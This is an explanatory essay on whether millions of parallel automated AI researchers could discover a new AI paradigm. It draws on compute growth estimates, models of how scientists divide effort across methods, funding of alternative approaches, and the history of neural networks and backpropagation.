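# Could millions of AI researchers working in parallel find a new AI paradigm?

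## The claim that many AI researchers could find a new paradigm

AI research consists largely of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems now do parts of this work. An automated researcher is an AI agent that does all of it with little or no human help. Because the agent is software, a company that has one can run many copies of it at once. The copies share the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, but they may have different instructions and histories.

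Some writers on AI expect millions of AI researchers to change what research can find. Human researchers are few, and they tend to crowd into approaches that already work. Millions of AI copies could also try the unlikely approaches, and one of these might be better than the way people build AI today. The idea is hard to assess, partly because it combines several claims and people disagree about what would count as a new paradigm.

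### What would count as a new paradigm

A paradigm is the set of methods that a research field shares. In AI today, those methods start with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable weights, usually in a design called the transformer. Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous body of text and other material that people produced, adjusting the weights until it predicts well what comes next. They then tune it on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. After that the weights stay fixed. The finished model can reason at length, look things up and use tools, but this doesn't change the weights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes the paradigm in similar terms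 and adds that the later tuning stages have recently begun to match or overtake pretraining in the computing power they use.

Many improvements refine this recipe without replacing it. In a sparse mixture-of-experts network, each input passes through only some parts of the network, so developers can build a bigger model without a matching increase in the computation needed to run it. The language model Chinchilla outperformed larger models because its developers balanced the amount of training data against the size of the network.

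A paradigm jump replaces a core part of the old recipe. Computer vision made such a jump after 2012, when the success of AlexNet, a neural network trained on the labelled image collection ImageNet, persuaded researchers to let networks learn visual features instead of designing them by hand. Genewein and colleagues suggest pretraining by reinforcement learning as a possible future jump. A system would then learn from acting instead of from human text, as today's models do.

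Researchers differ, though, on what counts as a new paradigm. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, lists several "notable paradigm shifts". Two of them are ways of tuning a pretrained model: reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The DeepMind report places such tuning inside the current paradigm. It even classes continual learning, the ability to go on learning after release, as an evolution of that paradigm, because a large community is already working on it. If a new paradigm has to replace a core part of the old one, tuning by reward is a refinement, since it keeps the pretrained network. But the looser usage is common. By Weston and Foerster's list, the field has had a new paradigm every few years since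 2012, while by the strict definition it may have had only one.

### Six premises

The claim that many automated researchers could find a paradigm jump holds only if six things are true:

1. Better paradigms than today's exist among the directions that researchers have not explored.
2. People neglect those directions for reasons that do not bind AI systems, such as the needs of a career.
3. Very many attempts are affordable.
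4. The attempts differ from one another.
5. Someone, or some system, can recognise a success at bearable cost.
6. Developers can quickly turn the success into something that outdoes the old recipe.

The claim needs all six to hold, so a sceptic has to refute only one. Money helps with some far more than others. More hardware makes attempts cheaper and may make a success easier to recognise, but it cannot produce a better paradigm if none exists. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher that all favour the same idea will also achieve little more than one copy would.

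Genewein and colleagues treat "algorithmic paradigm shifts" as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, but they decline to forecast them because they consider predicting such shifts and their effects "near impossible". They spend most of their discussion of this route on evolutions of the current paradigm, though they do say that a shift is most likely to come once that paradigm reaches its limits. They seem right not to dismiss the route just because nobody can forecast it, but they give no estimate of how likely a search would be to succeed.

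Their list of possible obstacles is more informative because several bear directly on the premises. They call it an open question whether copies of one language model, differing only in prompts and context, gain much from working as a group. They also warn that developers may recognise a paradigm shift only at sufficient scale, and that reaching this scale would take extra work and investment on hardware and software that may not suit the new approach.

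They also describe an "abstraction barrier", co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. They imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it would reason its way to general relativity. This is a thought experiment, and readers need not accept its conclusion, but it separates two explanations for why people might have missed a better paradigm, which the optimistic argument tends to merge. Automated researchers would help if the paradigm was merely unfashionable, but if people lacked the concept for it, a model trained on what they wrote would lack it too.

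### Where the millions come from

The large numbers in this debate come from extrapolating growth in computing power. In an example from the DeepMind report, AI reaches human level, the best models then stop improving, and running one is at first so expensive that the world can afford only 1,000 instances. Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, keeps growing tenfold a year. There would be 10,000 instances after one year and 1,000 × 10⁵, or 100 million, after five years. The resources available after five years could instead run 1 million instances a hundred times faster.

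The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the inputs. The starting figure of 1,000 is assumed for the sake of argument. The tenfold annual growth comes from multiplying three trends: computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. They note that other published estimates are higher and that each factor is uncertain.

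The instances in the example are general AI systems at roughly the level of the median person across most cognitive tasks. The median person is not a machine-learning researcher, so 100 million instances are not yet equivalent to 100 million researchers. Elsewhere, the report says it is hard to believe that "hundreds of thousands or even millions" of artificial assistants or researchers would have a negligible effect on progress, and it calls such numbers plausible after a few years. It cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A little over a year of growth in effective compute would be enough to increase the number of artificial researchers 18-fold. The report limits this argument to the thinking part of research, since experiments need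 computing power of their own.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a different calculation and get faster growth. They estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year and that the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year, so the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. The table below applies three growth rates to 1,000 initial copies. The bottom two rows use the published rates, and the top row uses the DeepMind calculation without algorithmic progress.

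| What grows | Yearly factor | Copies after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar and investment only | 3.75 | 3,750 | about 53,000 | about 740,000 |
| The same, with better algorithms (Genewein and colleagues) | 10 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Cheaper running and more hardware for it (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 25 | 25,000 | about 16 million | about 10 billion |

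Without better algorithms, the number of AI researchers does not reach one million in five years. Reaching millions would therefore require years of successful research on making models cheaper to run, during a period when research on making them more capable is assumed to have stalled. That combination is itself an assumption, though a possible one, because making a known ability cheaper may well be easier than finding a new one.

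The 25-fold figure is also uncertain. It rests mainly on a price comparison. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-3.5; less than three years later a faster model with a better score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, cost about $0.04. This 500-fold drop is in the price of matching an old exam score, and the price of a given level of research ability might fall at a different rate. A footnote in the paper also says that if developers make a model cheaper to run by shrinking the network, halving the running cost takes a fourfold gain in effective training compute, rather than the twofold gain assumed in the main text. At that rate, a tenfold yearly gain cuts running costs about threefold, and the population grows about eightfold a year, close to the DeepMind figure.

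MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't expect 25-fold growth to last. They think the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop further growth. They allow for a further 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency and another 10,000-fold increase in hardware for running models. Multiplying these gives a hundred-billion-fold increase over a decade, or a little more than tenfold a year on average.

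### From more copies to more discovery

MacAskill and Moorhouse define "AI research effort" as the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to match the contribution of all active AI systems. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They argue that once the AI contribution is as large as the human one and growing many-fold, the total must surge, and a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. They assume that research effort rises in step with the number of AI researchers, and concede in a footnote that there is room for disagreement. The whole argument about paradigms depends on whether that assumption holds. A million copies of an AI might contribute as much as a million researchers when there are a million separate problems to solve, but far less when progress requires one unfamiliar idea.

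One of their own examples also suggests that a very large number of weaker minds may not add up to a better one. To show how much a more capable system can be worth, they cite the 1999 game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves proposed by four strong players. They use the game to argue that the 25-fold figure is too low, since developers can spend some of their gains on smarter models instead of more numerous ones. However, voting is a poor way to pool effort, and a search that needs only one success might do better.

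They also consider whether each generation of AI could improve the software of the next. For progress to be rapid and sustained, each doubling of research input must at least double performance, and this must hold over many doublings. If one generation doubles performance and the next improves it only by a factor of 1.5, the acceleration fades. From estimates of past gains in several areas of software, they put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even. Those estimates track efficiency, which mostly improves by refinement, so they provide little evidence about how often a field adopts a new paradigm.

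### How soon a new paradigm might come

In his May 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses timing without using a model of research. He is answering people who think human-level AI is far away because large language models can never match human intelligence. He accepts their premise for the sake of argument and asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to the reasoning models of 2024. Critics such as Yann LeCun think the field went wrong at the transformer, so on their view the next paradigm would still share most of its ancestry with today's.

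He estimates the waiting time with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in nine years. He expects an advance as large as deep learning in sixteen. He also gives a 25 per cent chance that an advance the size of the transformer will come within three years, and the same chance that one the size of deep learning will come within five.

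These numbers fit a simple formula. If *T* years have passed since the last advance, and the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between that advance and the next, then the chance that the next one arrives within *t* more years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). With *T* = 9, the chance is one half within nine years and one quarter within three. The formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance of the transformer's size is more than 27 years away, and that the next of deep learning's size is more than 48 years away, which Alexander does not dwell on. The result depends heavily on what counts as an advance. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as a new paradigm, then *T* = 2 and the chance of another by 2028 is one half.

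Alexander regards his estimate of the wait as an upper bound. He says that easy discoveries run out as a field ages, but the field usually gains researchers too, and the two effects roughly cancel. AI, he adds, has gained researchers at an unprecedented rate and will soon add AI systems to its workforce. This last point assumes that automated researchers can help find new paradigms, and he doesn't support that claim here. If they turn out to be poor at it, there is much less reason to expect a wait shorter than his estimate.

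He also attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up. The industry has now done that, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm could give it enormous computing power immediately. But he thinks companies will not risk pursuing alternatives while scaling language models still produces results. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals that "they already have lying around". If he is right, companies neglect alternatives for commercial reasons, and automated researchers might neglect them too, because the companies that owned them would decide what they worked on.

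### Should people stay in the search?

Weston and Foerster expect new paradigms to come soonest from people and AI systems working together, because the two are good at different things and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself unaided. They want developers to train models specifically to collaborate on research, including by working with people to propose unexplored directions, just as developers have trained models to code. They also think this would be safer, since people could steer at every step.

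They cite past advances as evidence that research help would be worthwhile. In each case, a new method arrived together with new data: AlexNet with ImageNet, transformers with text from the web, and reinforcement learning with collections of checkable problems. Each advance took people a great deal of effort and many failed attempts. The pairing with data matters for a mass search because a good method tried without the right data might look like a failure. But these cases don't show that joint research is faster than automated research, since people made all of the advances and there was no automated research to compare them with. Human partners would probably make the attempts more varied, but they might also steer the search away from ideas that people have always found unpromising.

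Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, gives a different paradigm a larger role than any of these writers. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he argues that language models will not lead to superintelligence and that a simpler, more brain-like learning method will. He expects this method to need surprisingly little computing power, and little further research between its first impressive results and superintelligence. If he is right, ideas can be tested with little computing power and developed quickly, and nearly all of the difficulty lies in finding the right one. A mass search would then be at its most useful, although a small group of people might find it first.

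Two of the arguments above count against Byrnes's view. Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten that a new paradigm will most likely take over where language models stop working and continue progress at the same rate, with no sudden leap. Genewein and colleagues think today's recipe could grow smoothly towards human-level AI as components are added, in which case there may be no point at which a new paradigm replaces it. They accept that some faults may need major changes, particularly those that come from training on large fixed datasets. The disagreement with Byrnes is over whether one compact idea is missing or a long list of parts, and a search by many copies looks much more promising if it is one compact idea.

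### How far research was automated by autumn 2026

These writers were all describing systems that did not yet exist. The companies' own reports give some idea of how close current systems are, though each company is assessing itself. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

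OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced on 6 September that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028. OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities", so they also still choose which unlikely directions to try.

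## Why many cheap attempts at unlikely ideas might succeed

A long shot is a research direction that is unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did. One person who pursues a long shot will almost certainly fail, but if a thousand people each pursue a different one, at least one of them may well succeed.

If each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, it fails with chance 1 − *p*. *N* independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

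1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, ten attempts give about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success, 1,000 give 63 per cent and 3,000 give 95 per cent. A researcher whose serious attempts each took three or four years could make about ten in a career, and would have a 99 per cent chance of never succeeding. A field with a thousand such researchers would have better than even odds of at least one success.

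The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. If 1,000 copies of a model came up with ten distinct ideas and tried each a hundred times, the chance of a success would be about 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent. The formula also requires *p* to be above zero. If there is an even chance that none of the untried ideas is any good, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above one half. Finally, a large search will also turn up many ideas that only look good, and the formula leaves out the work of telling them from real successes.

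*p* is likely to fall during a search, because sensible people try the most promising ideas first. Suppose the first 1,000 ideas each have a 0.001 chance of success, and that chance halves with every further 1,000 ideas. The chance of at least one success then levels off at about 86 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the first few thousand attempts, so a million attempts would be scarcely better than ten thousand.

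### Why people avoid long shots

Universities and funders judge researchers largely on what they publish, and a failed long shot usually leaves little to publish. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists’ Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) describes a tension between this pressure to publish and the drive to innovate. According to a summary by Knowledge Lab, Evans's research group at the University of Chicago, risky work was more likely to be ignored but also more likely to have a high impact. Its average reward was higher than that of conservative work, but not by enough to make up for the risk. After studying the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, the researchers concluded that scientists who took risks anyway were most plausibly gambling on extraordinary success.

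Competition for grants probably adds to the caution. The Nautilus article *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative* reported that the US National Institutes of Health was funding more lead researchers over 65 than under 35, and described this as unlikely to make biomedicine bolder.

Risky work might die out even if scientists didn't worry about their careers. O'Connor (2018), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, points out that conservative scientists can train students to carry on a successful project, and those students can then found their own groups. A success from risky work is hard to repeat, so the scientist has less to pass on.

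Paying scientists for effort instead of results would remove some of the risk. In FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article on risk-taking in science, the biologist Carl Bergstrom says scientists might take more risks if they billed by the hour, as lawyers do. He says this doesn't happen because somebody would have to check that they were working, and most academics would hate that.

People are also drawn to a method because it already works. *The clinical trials puzzle*, a study of how drug developers choose which proteins to target, found that they keep choosing proteins that others have already tested. They add only about 21 new targets a year, and 175 drugs, or 17 per cent of the total, target the same protein.

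### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a community of disinterested truth-seekers could do even worse than one subject to these pressures. He imagines chemists trying to work out the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance, so all of them use it. In his story, only model-building could have revealed the structure, so they still haven't found it.

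In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, *n* people working on a method succeed with chance *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as workers are added. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both work, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

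He gives no numerical example, but suppose there are 100 chemists, with *p* = 0.6 for crystallography, *p* = 0.3 for models and *k* = 0.1 for both. Thirty people then bring either method to 95 per cent of its maximum chance of success. A chemist working alone has a 5.7 per cent chance with crystallography and a 2.9 per cent chance with models, so crystallography is the sensible choice for each of them. But if they all choose it, nobody builds models, even though adding people to crystallography hardly helps once it has 50.

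| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| A planner maximises the field's chance | 53 | 47 | 89.4% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 68 | 32 | 88.7% |

The bottom row comes from Kitcher's second community, whose members care only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. When all 100 chemists use crystallography, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize, while the first to switch to models would have a 2.9 per cent chance. Chemists keep switching until nobody gains by it, which divides them between the methods almost as well as a planner would.

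Selfishness may not spread researchers across methods, however, when a method needs a critical mass. Kitcher has a second formula for methods that yield little to the first few people and then improve rapidly. If each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, someone who leaves crystallography by themselves has about a 0.1 per cent chance of winning the prize, against 0.6 per cent for staying. So nobody leaves, although moving 30 people would raise the field's chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent. With these figures, a laboratory of eight or more would gain by switching together, so Kitcher sees some value in laboratory directors who can take their staff with them.

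Kitcher's chemists have an easier task than anyone looking for a new AI paradigm, because they know both methods and the odds of each, and can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised his model. In their alternative, which Weisberg describes on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches and can judge each one only by trying it. That seems closer to the search for a paradigm, where most of the difficulty may be in thinking of a second method at all.

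### Credit for being first

The priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, works something like Kitcher's prize. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treats the rule as a way to spread effort across research programmes to society's benefit. In his version, as Rubin and Schneider describe it in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, scientists are rewarded only for achievement, whatever their effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. Scientists therefore weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect from it, and the most promising programme attracts the most people but not everyone.

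The rule works imperfectly, as a small example shows. Suppose nine researchers work on programme A, which has a 60 per cent chance of reaching some goal. A tenth would raise this to 61 per cent, and further recruits would add nothing. Nobody works on programme B. One person there would have a 5 per cent chance of success, and if B succeeds, it does so before A. The tenth researcher would help the field more in B, because the chance that at least one programme succeeds would then be 62 per cent. But the tenth joins A, where an equal share of the 61 per cent gives a 6.1 per cent chance of the credit, compared with 5 per cent in B. A thirteenth member of A would have only a 4.7 per cent chance, so the thirteenth researcher chooses B, three people later than would be best for the field.

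The delay could be indefinite for a very unlikely idea. If B's chance of success were 0.1 per cent, the credit for it would have to be about fifty times as much before anyone left a programme of twelve. A new paradigm might bring that much credit, but few people can risk planning a career around a one-in-a-thousand chance.

In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself examined ways the priority rule might fail. Rubin and Schneider add that credit goes to the person colleagues first associate with a discovery, who isn't always the one who made it. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but her criticism had no impact. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when a working deterministic theory had made people ready to listen, and he got the credit. If pioneers in unfashionable directions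 can expect to be overlooked, researchers have even less reason to pursue those directions.

### How scientists choose experiments

*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) tested whether real scientists search efficiently. It modelled biomedical knowledge as a network that experiments gradually uncover. The points in the network are molecules, and a discovery can be a new link between them (Ball, *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*). The data covered 30 years and, according to Nautilus, came from more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents on over 30,000 molecules.

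Scientists mostly explored near molecules that were already central and important. Rzhetsky and colleagues conclude that this probably helps careers but slows discovery. It slowed discovery most in mature fields, where scientists would have uncovered the network of molecules faster by taking more risks and repeating less. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) adds that caution also makes collective discovery more expensive.

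This is good evidence that the incentives in Kitcher's and Strevens's models have large effects. It is weaker evidence that AI has neglected paradigms, because a missing link between two known molecules fits within a framework scientists already have, whereas a new paradigm would be closer to a different framework. Experiments in machine learning are also often quicker than those in biomedicine, so researchers may have left fewer easily tested ideas unexplored.

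### Which of these reasons apply to AI systems

A copy of an AI model has no career to protect, needs no grant, and gains nothing from being first. If its project fails, the owner can assign it another. The owner can also log everything the copy does and doesn't have to judge its effort by its results, so Bergstrom's difficulty disappears too. Kitcher describes the ideal division of labour by imagining a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all the scientists. A company with a million copies would come close to having one. It could assign thousands of copies to a new method on the same day, so the need for a critical mass would not be an obstacle.

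But companies have budgets, rivals and release dates, so they don't simply maximise the field's chance of a discovery. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 experiments. If each tests a refinement with a 10 per cent chance of making its models 1 per cent more efficient, it can expect about 100 successes, which compound to a 2.7-fold gain. If each instead tests an unlikely idea with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, there is a 37 per cent chance that they all fail. A new paradigm might be valuable enough to justify that risk, but a manager with a model due in three months would probably choose the refinements.

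Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, expects such caution to keep laboratories from pursuing new paradigms as long as scaling works. If budgets are the obstacle, automated researchers would help mainly by making unlikely ideas so cheap to try that a company could pursue thousands without giving up anything important.

Rivalry might also lead companies to try different approaches, as it does Kitcher's prize-seekers. A company with little hope of winning the race to scale has more to gain from trying something else. The incentive is weaker than in science, though, because a company with the second-best language model can still sell it, while the second scientist to make a discovery may get nothing. Rivals might also copy a new paradigm soon after it appeared, so the company that took the risk would keep only part of the reward.

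Some of the bias towards safe work could persist even if researchers had no incentive to favour it. The selection O'Connor describes requires only that repeatable successes are passed on more often than lucky ones. Developers might create the same selection if they trained research agents by rewarding successful experiments, because an agent that made small, reliable improvements would earn rewards far more often than one that gambled on unlikely ideas.

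More researchers may not produce more new ideas. James Evans told UChicago News that in every field his group has examined, the number of new ideas entering the accepted body of knowledge falls exponentially as the number of papers grows. He was describing human fields, but someone would also have to pick out the good ideas from the output of millions of AI researchers.

Researchers may also avoid a direction because they have correctly judged it unpromising. Expert judgement of research ideas is imperfect but surely better than chance, so neglected directions probably have a lower *p* on average than popular ones. Concerns about careers and credit explain why researchers would avoid an idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but they would also avoid an idea with no chance, so we can't tell which kind an idea is just from the fact that it is neglected.

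### How neglected the alternatives are now

The best-known alternatives to today's paradigm no longer lack funding. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes several start-ups whose founders doubt that larger language models will be enough. Most are pursuing either world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes and how actions affect it, or reinforcement learning without human examples.

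| Start-up | Leading figure | Approach | Recent funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that also predict the results of actions | over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning from experience | over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

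The five sums total more than $3.3 billion. Ineffable's plan resembles Genewein and colleagues' example of a future paradigm jump, since Silver wants intelligence to come from experience and play, without imitating human data. He led the work on AlphaZero, a program that beat the chess engine Stockfish without training on example games.

Large companies are also looking for new approaches. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world, and Meta later hired the leader of that effort. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 per cent. Alexander's claim is therefore too strong if it means that laboratories don't pursue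 alternatives. It may still be right about the largest investments, since a team or a prominent hire costs much less than moving a company's main training runs to an untested method.

The money is also unevenly spread. Unreasonable Labs, the only one of the five that draws on the rule-based AI of fifty years ago, raised about 0.4 per cent of the total. Nearly all the rest went to two broad directions that well-known researchers have championed for years. A billion dollars placed on one of these as a single large bet could instead pay for 1,000 attempts at a million dollars each. If automated researchers have an advantage, it should be among ideas with no famous advocate, where *p* is probably lowest and nobody has a good estimate of it.

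Some of these ideas won't be cheap to try. World models need video of ordinary life, preferably filmed from a first-person viewpoint, which is much harder to obtain than text. Start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Despite such efforts, Cameron compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's small and long-superseded language model. A million software copies could propose a hundred variations on such a model in an afternoon, but they couldn't film the video it needs.

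Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that a scaled-up language model might invent what it lacks, such as a way to keep learning after release, "because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks getting outside the current paradigm will be too hard for language models. Secure careers and larger budgets wouldn't remove this doubt, because it is about the systems' ability.

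## Did neglect delay neural networks and diffusion models?

Researchers neglect both good and bad ideas. Neural networks and diffusion models were two good ones that few people once believed in. Neural networks now underlie nearly all of AI. Diffusion models, which use a neural network to make pictures by removing noise in small steps, became the basis of the best-known image generators. If neglect delayed these ideas, a larger workforce might have developed them years sooner. But a long delay doesn't prove that neglect was the cause, because an idea may have to wait for faster computers.

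Neglect delayed a breakthrough only if few people were working on it at an earlier time when the available hardware, data and supporting ideas were enough to show its worth. If these were first all available in year *F* and the breakthrough came in year *A*, neglect can account for at most *A* − *F* years of delay. For example, if the necessary chips went on sale only a year before the breakthrough, neglect delayed it by at most a year, however badly the field had treated the idea's supporters.

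Supporting ideas make *F* hard to determine. More researchers can find a missing idea sooner, but they can do little to speed up progress in computer chips. A strict version of the test counts only ideas that someone had already published. A generous version assumes that extra researchers would have found the missing ideas as soon as hardware and data allowed. The true delay from neglect probably lies between the two estimates.

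### The perceptron and its critics

In the 1950s, Cornell scientist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. A simple rule adjusts the weights after each mistake. IISc's *The Perceptron* recounts that the US Navy unveiled the perceptron in 1958 as a program on an IBM 704, a giant computer. After about fifty trials, it could distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

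Such a machine can't follow some simple rules. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b*, and should answer yes only when exactly one input is 1. Each weight must exceed the threshold *t*, and *t* can't be negative, because the answer must be no when both inputs are 0. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved more general limits of this sort, for tasks such as deciding whether a figure is in one piece. A second layer of adjustable weights solves the two-input problem, but nobody then had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would prove "sterile".

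Many people blame the book for what followed. IISc's article cites scientific rivalry as a key reason the perceptron's promise took nearly half a century to fulfil. Papert (1988) wrote that the standard history gave him a part in a "romantic story" about two sister sciences, one modelled on the brain and the other artificial.

In the official history of neural networks, Minsky and Papert showed that the networks could make no further progress, so the field had to abandon them. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules and symbols, was becoming an established field with its own funding and authorities. Researchers closer to the subject could interpret the same results differently, and people rewrote the official history when neural networks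 revived in the late 1980s.

Funding was also unequal. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, an anonymous online history, Olazaran quotes a Navy research director as saying that the defence agency ARPA spent more on symbolic AI than the Navy spent on Rosenblatt.

This is fairly good evidence that few people were trying after 1969, and that others stayed away partly for reasons besides the mathematics. It doesn't show whether a larger group would have succeeded. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, also describes training multilayer networks as the field's "reverse salient", a historian's term for the lagging part that holds up a whole technology. Training was a real obstacle, and it remains unclear how soon someone could have overcome it.

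### Several inventions of backpropagation

Backpropagation removed this obstacle. The method runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards one layer at a time to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

Control engineers used calculations similar to backpropagation in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, without applying it to neural networks, and Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis. David Parker and Yann LeCun each rediscovered it in the mid-1980s. It became popular only in 1986, after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a network trained this way could form useful internal representations of its inputs.

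A lack of computing power can't explain this delay. In one of the 1986 demonstrations, a network with fewer than 600 connections learned family relationships by going through 100 facts 1,500 times. With about six arithmetic operations per connection for each fact, the run takes roughly half a billion operations. The IBM 704 could do about 12,000 additions a second, so it would have needed around twelve hours, or five days at a tenth of that speed. On the strict test, neglect may have caused a delay of up to sixteen years, from Linnainmaa's publication in 1970 to the demonstrations of 1986.

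The field had enough people who could invent the method, but too few who would try it on neural networks and too few colleagues who would take the results seriously. A thousand extra researchers would have saved time by testing the idea and persuading somebody to build on it. If they had only proposed ideas, a few of them might have invented the method too.

### Computers and data before AlexNet

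Recognising photographs is much harder than learning 100 facts about families. By the time AlexNet succeeded at it in 2012, computers were far more powerful and datasets far larger.

| Date | System | Computer | Operations per second | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Perceptron demonstration | IBM 704 | about 12,000 | about 50 trials with marked cards |
| 1989 | LeCun's reader of handwritten digits | Sun workstation | about 1 million | 7,291 digits |
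| 2012 | AlexNet | Two graphics chips | about 3 trillion at most | 1.2 million photographs |

The digit reader had about 10,000 adjustable weights and took three days to train, while AlexNet had 60 million and took five or six days. Training AlexNet on the 1989 workstation would have taken more than ten thousand years. A fast desktop computer in 2000, running at perhaps a billion operations a second, would still have needed a decade or more. One government supercomputer reached a trillion operations a second in the late 1990s, but a small group with an unfashionable idea would have had little chance of using it for weeks.

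The training photographs would have been just as hard to get in the 1970s. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the perceptron controversy* puts disk storage in that decade at between 5 megabytes and some hundreds of megabytes. AlexNet's training pictures, stored as uncompressed 256-by-256 colour images, take up about 236 gigabytes, which would fill nearly 800 disks of 300 megabytes. Even with enough storage, nobody could have cheaply collected that many varied photographs before the web.

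Better ideas would have helped somewhat even with the old machines. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit reader and applied techniques from the following three decades. He cut its errors by about 60 per cent without more data or a larger network. But the original network could already read these tiny images of digits. Sorting photographs into a thousand categories is much harder, and probably needed the larger network and dataset as well as better techniques.

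*Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*, an anonymous web page, combines the two explanations. It attributes more than a decade of lost funding to Minsky and Papert's criticism. But it treats 1986 to 2012 as the years when people produced what neural networks had lacked: graphics chips, ImageNet and techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to make it rely less on memorised examples.

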